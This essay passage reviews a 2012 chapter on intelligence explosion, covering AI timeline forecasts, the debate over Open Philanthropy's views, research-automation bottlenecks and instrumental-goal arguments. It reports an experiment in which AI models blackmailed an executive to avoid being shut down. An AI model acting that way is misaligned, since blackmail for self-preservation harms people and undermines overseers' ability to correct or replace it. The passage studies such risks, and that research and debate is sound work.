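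Muehlhauser acknowledged that this kind of reasoning may have little effect on forecasts. He had sometimes changed another forecaster's mind about one part of a model, such as how to treat AI's long years of low funding, but the forecaster's final date rarely changed. He suspected that the same might be true of his own date.

### Lessons from old forecasts

Many people dismiss forecasts of human-level AI because researchers have been making them since the 1950s and have always been wrong. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser traced many of the well-known predictions to their original sources. He found real hype between 1956 and 1973, some of it from I. J. Good, who first proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1962 Good guessed that it would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give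 or take ten years.

But later writers have exaggerated the hype. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, is famous for predicting in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs done face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article's reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misnamed the robot he was writing about.

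Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. Earlier failed predictions are therefore a weaker reason to discount the 2012 chapter, since they came mainly from one generation of researchers, whose successors had learned to be careful. The databases of past predictions are also weaker evidence as a result. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he used came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012.

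Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asked whether people can forecast ten or more years ahead, and found that we can learn surprisingly little from past attempts. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could refer to a program that can only pass IQ tests. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were confident in the forecasts they got wrong. They had little incentive to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their results with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy.

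By these standards the 2012 chapter is a poor forecast, since its main claim has neither a probability nor an exact test. Muehlhauser's 2015 study fixed both problems. The 2019 study is also relevant to Muehlhauser and Salamon's low opinion of experts. The best-known evidence that experts' accuracy falls toward chance as they predict further ahead comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose "long-term" results in 2005 were mostly for predictions three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen by less than he had assumed. There is little data to support either trusting or ignoring experts' predictions about 2100.

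### Yudkowsky against biological anchors

Other Open Philanthropy staff wrote its later reports on timelines. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra revived the comparison with the brain in a more careful form, known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. As Scott Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors* (2022), that much computation is far too expensive at first, but computing gets cheaper, the economy grows, and AI companies' share of investment rises. The forecast is the year when some company can afford it.

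Cotra was forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Her median was about 2050. *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, has slightly rounder figures for her method: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky criticized the method in a long 2021 essay. He argued that the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about algorithms and thinking, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. He said forecasters can plot only the first, and that ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast. He thought this was why brain comparisons had failed since Moravec's day and would keep failing.

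Cotra's own inputs give this some support. Her middle estimates of the computation required ran from about 10²⁸ operations, if training resembles a human childhood, to 10⁴¹, if it resembles the whole of evolution. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years. Epoch AI found that for language models it has halved about every eight months, and that error alone would make her dates too late. But a forecaster can correct such an error. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, changed Cotra's inputs to values he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters are starting with an intuition and choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo said the model had changed his intuitions.

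### The charge against Open Philanthropy

In December 2025, Yudkowsky shifted the argument from method to funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement around it had held bad beliefs, with a median of 30 years or more to human-level AI and a chance of ruin below 10%. He compared the organization to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, telling the passengers there is a 10% chance that it will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. He said these beliefs had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. Its staff had told him to expect decisions on MIRI's grants to be based on roughly those views.

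He invited people to prove him wrong, but he wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or greater fear of ruin had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views.

People who replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* largely accepted its account of those beliefs. One former grantee agreed that around 2020 OpenPhil's view was roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin. Karnofsky, who oversaw its AI work from 2016 to 2022, said that in late 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. He now gives it more than a 50% chance by about 2031.

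They disputed that the beliefs had determined what was funded. Karnofsky wrote that a 10% chance of AI within two decades had seemed ample reason for urgency, and that he spent much of his time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. In 2016 he had said publicly that the chance of AI within twenty years was important to how highly he ranked the cause. Another respondent estimated that most of the safety funding targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and more danger than the official medians implied, because those seemed the easiest to influence. The former grantee recalled that staff had refused to share an opinion because they feared grantees would adopt it.

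Open Philanthropy had also developed a forecast with shorter timelines. Tom Davidson's report on how AI might speed up its own development appeared two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021. That date answers the suspicion that ChatGPT prompted the report. The early model still doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test, because the report could have swayed few outsiders before it came out.

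Yudkowsky was not satisfied, because he thought researchers learn what a funder wants to hear. He suspected the same of professional forecasters, some of whom had given AI almost no chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Someone replied that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress. Cotra had expected billion-dollar training runs in 2025, while a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Yudkowsky granted that the forecasters might just have been bad at forecasting AI.

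On this evidence he was right that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long, at least in the view of the man who then ran its AI work. The claim that those timelines dictated its grants looks much weaker, although Open Philanthropy's defense relies heavily on insiders' memories. The history of his own institute also suggests that the mistake was not peculiar to Open Philanthropy. In 2013 MIRI's executive director had a median of 2065 and one of its leading researchers had 2083, both later than Cotra's, although she had seven more years of deep learning to learn from.

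Another reply compared Cotra's record with Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he guessed that just scaling up ChatGPT would not produce human-level AI, and that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Read literally, the bet and the 2022 comment suggest a median of 2028 to 2030 for the end of the world, although both were partly jokes. The critic reckoned that Yudkowsky will have done better than Cotra if AI capable of replacing humanity arrives before 2037, which the critic thought 55% likely, and worse if it arrives later. Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things, and that he had for years been telling people to stop trading timelines like astrological signs.

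Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take the same position on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* They decline to name a date and urge people to act soon because nobody knows when it will come. Their position is close to that of the 2012 chapter, but Muehlhauser and Salamon were thinking about a century, while Yudkowsky and Soares give ten years as their example of a long wait.

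## Have its arguments for an intelligence explosion and its dangers held up?

Muehlhauser and Salamon's second claim was that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow human-level AI, because software has advantages over brains. The skull limits brain size, but a machine could fill a warehouse. Nerve fibers carry signals at about 75 meters per second at most, while a program can move to faster hardware. Once one AI works, its owners can make as many copies as their computers can run, edit the program, and keep the changes that help. Copies with the same goals would also avoid many of the conflicts that make large groups of people inefficient.

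Greater capability helps an AI achieve almost any goal, so a goal-directed AI has a reason to improve itself. Once it can design AI better than people do, it can act on that reason and start the feedback loop that Good described. Muehlhauser and Salamon allowed for AIs that improve other AIs, so their argument does not require a single machine that rewrites itself.

Copying AI systems has turned out to be as useful as Muehlhauser and Salamon expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. But people chose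 the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Editing AI systems has gone less smoothly. Developers can retrain a neural network, but its flaws are not in particular lines of code that they could find and rewrite.

### The bottleneck calculation

A footnote in the chapter deals with bottlenecks. As long as people have to do part of the research, their part limits the pace. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it in no time at all, then

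speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Raising the automated share from 50% to 51% increases the speed-up only from 2x to 2.04x, while raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the speed-up from 50x to 100x. Automation could therefore have modest effects for years and then a very large one as the last human tasks are automated.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has run into a textbook example, because Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

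The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, but real research is more flexible. METR's Thomas Kwa, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, points out that if non-coding work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a fixed limit. That limit would be a doubling if non-coding work initially took half the time. Yet in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Either people have shifted their effort toward work that AI speeds up, or much of the extra code has little value. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

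The calculation also leaves out the computing power that experiments require. If a fifth of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments to finish, automating everything else can speed it up fivefold at most. The calculation also treats later discoveries as no harder than earlier ones, although researchers usually find the easy ideas first.

### Does each improvement pay for the next?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated whether self-improvement would sustain itself as an open question about returns on cognitive investment. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and further growth apparently remained advantageous throughout, which suggests that returns do not collapse just below the human level. This evidence is indirect at best, because natural selection acting on brains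 has little in common with engineers looking for a better training method.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quantifies the problem. Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

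Whether software progress speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Forethought cites a median estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling of software takes 18% less time than the one before, while at 0.8 it takes 19% more.

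These estimates are too weak to settle the matter. They measure effort by the number of researchers in a field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. No past growth in research resembles the sudden addition of millions of AI workers. More seriously, researchers and computing power grew together in the past, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from computing power. If the two contribute equally, as Cotra (2026) assumes for a related calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and computing power stays fixed, the effective value of *r* halves. The central estimate falls to 0.7 and the range to 0.4 to 1.2, so a fizzle becomes the more likely outcome. Forethought answers that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, which would make fixed computing power less of a constraint. A company could test this by randomly assigning its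 researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more skeptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find, that physical limits and bottlenecks will slow progress, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. The chess example depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whatever the players' level. His other objections are good reasons to doubt that progress could keep accelerating for long.

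But Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument does not require each doubling to come faster than the last. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Every later doubling is slower, but the software still becomes about 30 times more capable within a year. It is unclear whether that would make a human-level system "vastly superhuman", since nobody knows how much 30 times as much research labor would achieve.

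### AI in AI research

The best evidence so far about AI speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

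The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Still, the acceleration exceeded at least one informed forecast. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors).

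In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, which was sensible because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and people still supervised the work.

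These figures are hard to reconcile. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more. Part of progress comes from larger training runs, so the software part has to go two to three times as fast. Experiments need computing power as well as people, so the researchers' output of work has to increase by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas have already been found, she raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff informally report. In the chapter's formula, a tenfold speed-up means that AI does 90% of the work. If Claude did 26% of the work and didn't help with the rest, the speed-up would be only 1.35 times. Claude also helps with projects that people lead, which may explain much of the difference, but Cotra's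 model or METR's estimate could also be wrong.

AI already does better than people at some AI research when the goal is fixed in advance. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Choosing which problems to work on is still mostly a human job.

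AI now makes AI research faster, which is the first part of the feedback loop. For an explosion to sustain itself, each round of improvement would also have to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, without people continually adding chips and staff. We cannot tell from one year at twice the old pace whether that will happen. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, among other material. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham, cited in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, argues that AIs can do research autonomously and still run into diminishing returns, so that a company gets the most from them first and then needs people again. Many models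 of an explosion assume that people are no longer needed.

Anthropic wrote in June that full self-improvement was "not inevitable" and had not yet happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

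Muehlhauser and Salamon expected an AI to improve itself because that would serve its goals. Today companies assign AI this work because better models bring in money and keep them ahead of competitors. This strengthens the second claim, since even an AI with no ambitions of its own can take part in the loop. It also means people could still stop the process, if they could agree to.

### Would such an AI be dangerous?

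Muehlhauser and Salamon's third claim does depend on an AI's goals. They argued that an AI with almost any final goal would try to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, become more capable and acquire resources. These are called convergent instrumental goals because they help achieve almost any other goal. A machine far more capable than people might harm them without hating them, by taking things they depend on and using them for something else.

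Some experiments have produced behavior of this kind. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one test, the model handled a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The blackmail disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict with its assigned goal.

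The scenario was artificial, with the secret in plain view and few options besides blackmail. The models may also have been imitating stories about threatened machines. When asked to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded it was a test. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case in real use. The experiment supports the claim that a model can act to preserve itself without being told to, but not the claim that nearly all capable AIs will.

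The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the broader claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open. He found no general tendency toward the other goals on the usual list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. That counts more against Muehlhauser and Salamon's strongest wording than against their warning that an uncontrolled explosion "could" be disastrous. Real AIs do not get their desires at random, and training could make them either safer or more dangerous than Gallow's imaginary agents.

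### Understanding values and caring about them

The chapter's remedy, Friendly AI, requires developers to specify what humans value, but people value many things and cannot easily write them down. A machine programmed only to maximize pleasure might keep everyone permanently drugged. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore preferred "a transparent design with a clearly definable utility function" (a rule that scores every possible outcome). They worried that opaque designs, including those based on the brain or produced by simulated evolution, "may not have a clear 'slot' in which to specify desirable goals".

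Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning has held up better than the design they preferred. Developers shape today's language models partly by rewarding the answers that human raters or other AIs prefer. The resulting tendencies are spread across billions of numbers, and developers have no utility function to inspect. They can describe the behavior they want in ordinary language and train the model toward it, which Muehlhauser and Salamon hardly anticipated, but they cannot yet confirm that the model has adopted those aims for every situation it might face.

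Language models also contain a great deal of information about human values, and people disagree about how much that matters. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be very hard to build a system that could evaluate outcomes roughly as a thoughtful person would. GPT-4 could already do this fairly well, and developers could use its evaluations to train other systems. He thought MIRI's researchers should admit that this part of the problem had proved easier than they expected.

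Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that he had misread them. They said they had always assumed that a superintelligence would understand human values, and that the hard part was to make it care about them. Another worry is that judgments good enough for everyday questions might fail once a much more capable system searched for outcomes that scored well on them.

Barnett has a point about the 2012 chapter, which treats specifying values as a large part of the problem. A language model can easily explain why drugging everyone is not what people mean by a good life. That knowledge makes the problem of control easier but doesn't solve it, because MIRI is also right that knowing human values is different from acting on them. In the blackmail experiment, some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway.

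### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson thought that Muehlhauser and Salamon had misdescribed the problem. In his printed reply, reproduced in full in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he quoted their warning with "descendants" in place of "AI" and argued that it makes little difference whether those descendants are machines or biological. Humanity's power has grown faster and faster, he argued, and its values have changed faster too, so older generations share more of their lives with younger ones who are more powerful and want different things. He added that parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success.

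Hanson called the proposed solution "value totalitarianism" because it would hold back growth until a central power was sure it could control how values change. He doubted this was feasible and was wary of the power it would require, but he conceded that it belonged among the options.

The person who reposted the reply answered that calling something a descendant does not make it one. People could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus their child and still have no reason to treat it like one. Anyone who builds an AI has to choose some design, and choosing a safe one wrongs nobody. A commenter added that children rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents. These are good answers for an AI built from scratch with alien goals. They are weaker for a system trained on human writing, because it does inherit something from people, though it can learn their words without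 coming to share their concerns.

Hanson was more clearly right about what the plan would require. He pointed out that transparent AI designs would have to be among the earliest and most efficient, and that either every team would have to adopt good values or the first team to succeed would have to stop the others. The most capable systems of 2026 are opaque, and several companies in at least two countries are competing to improve them.
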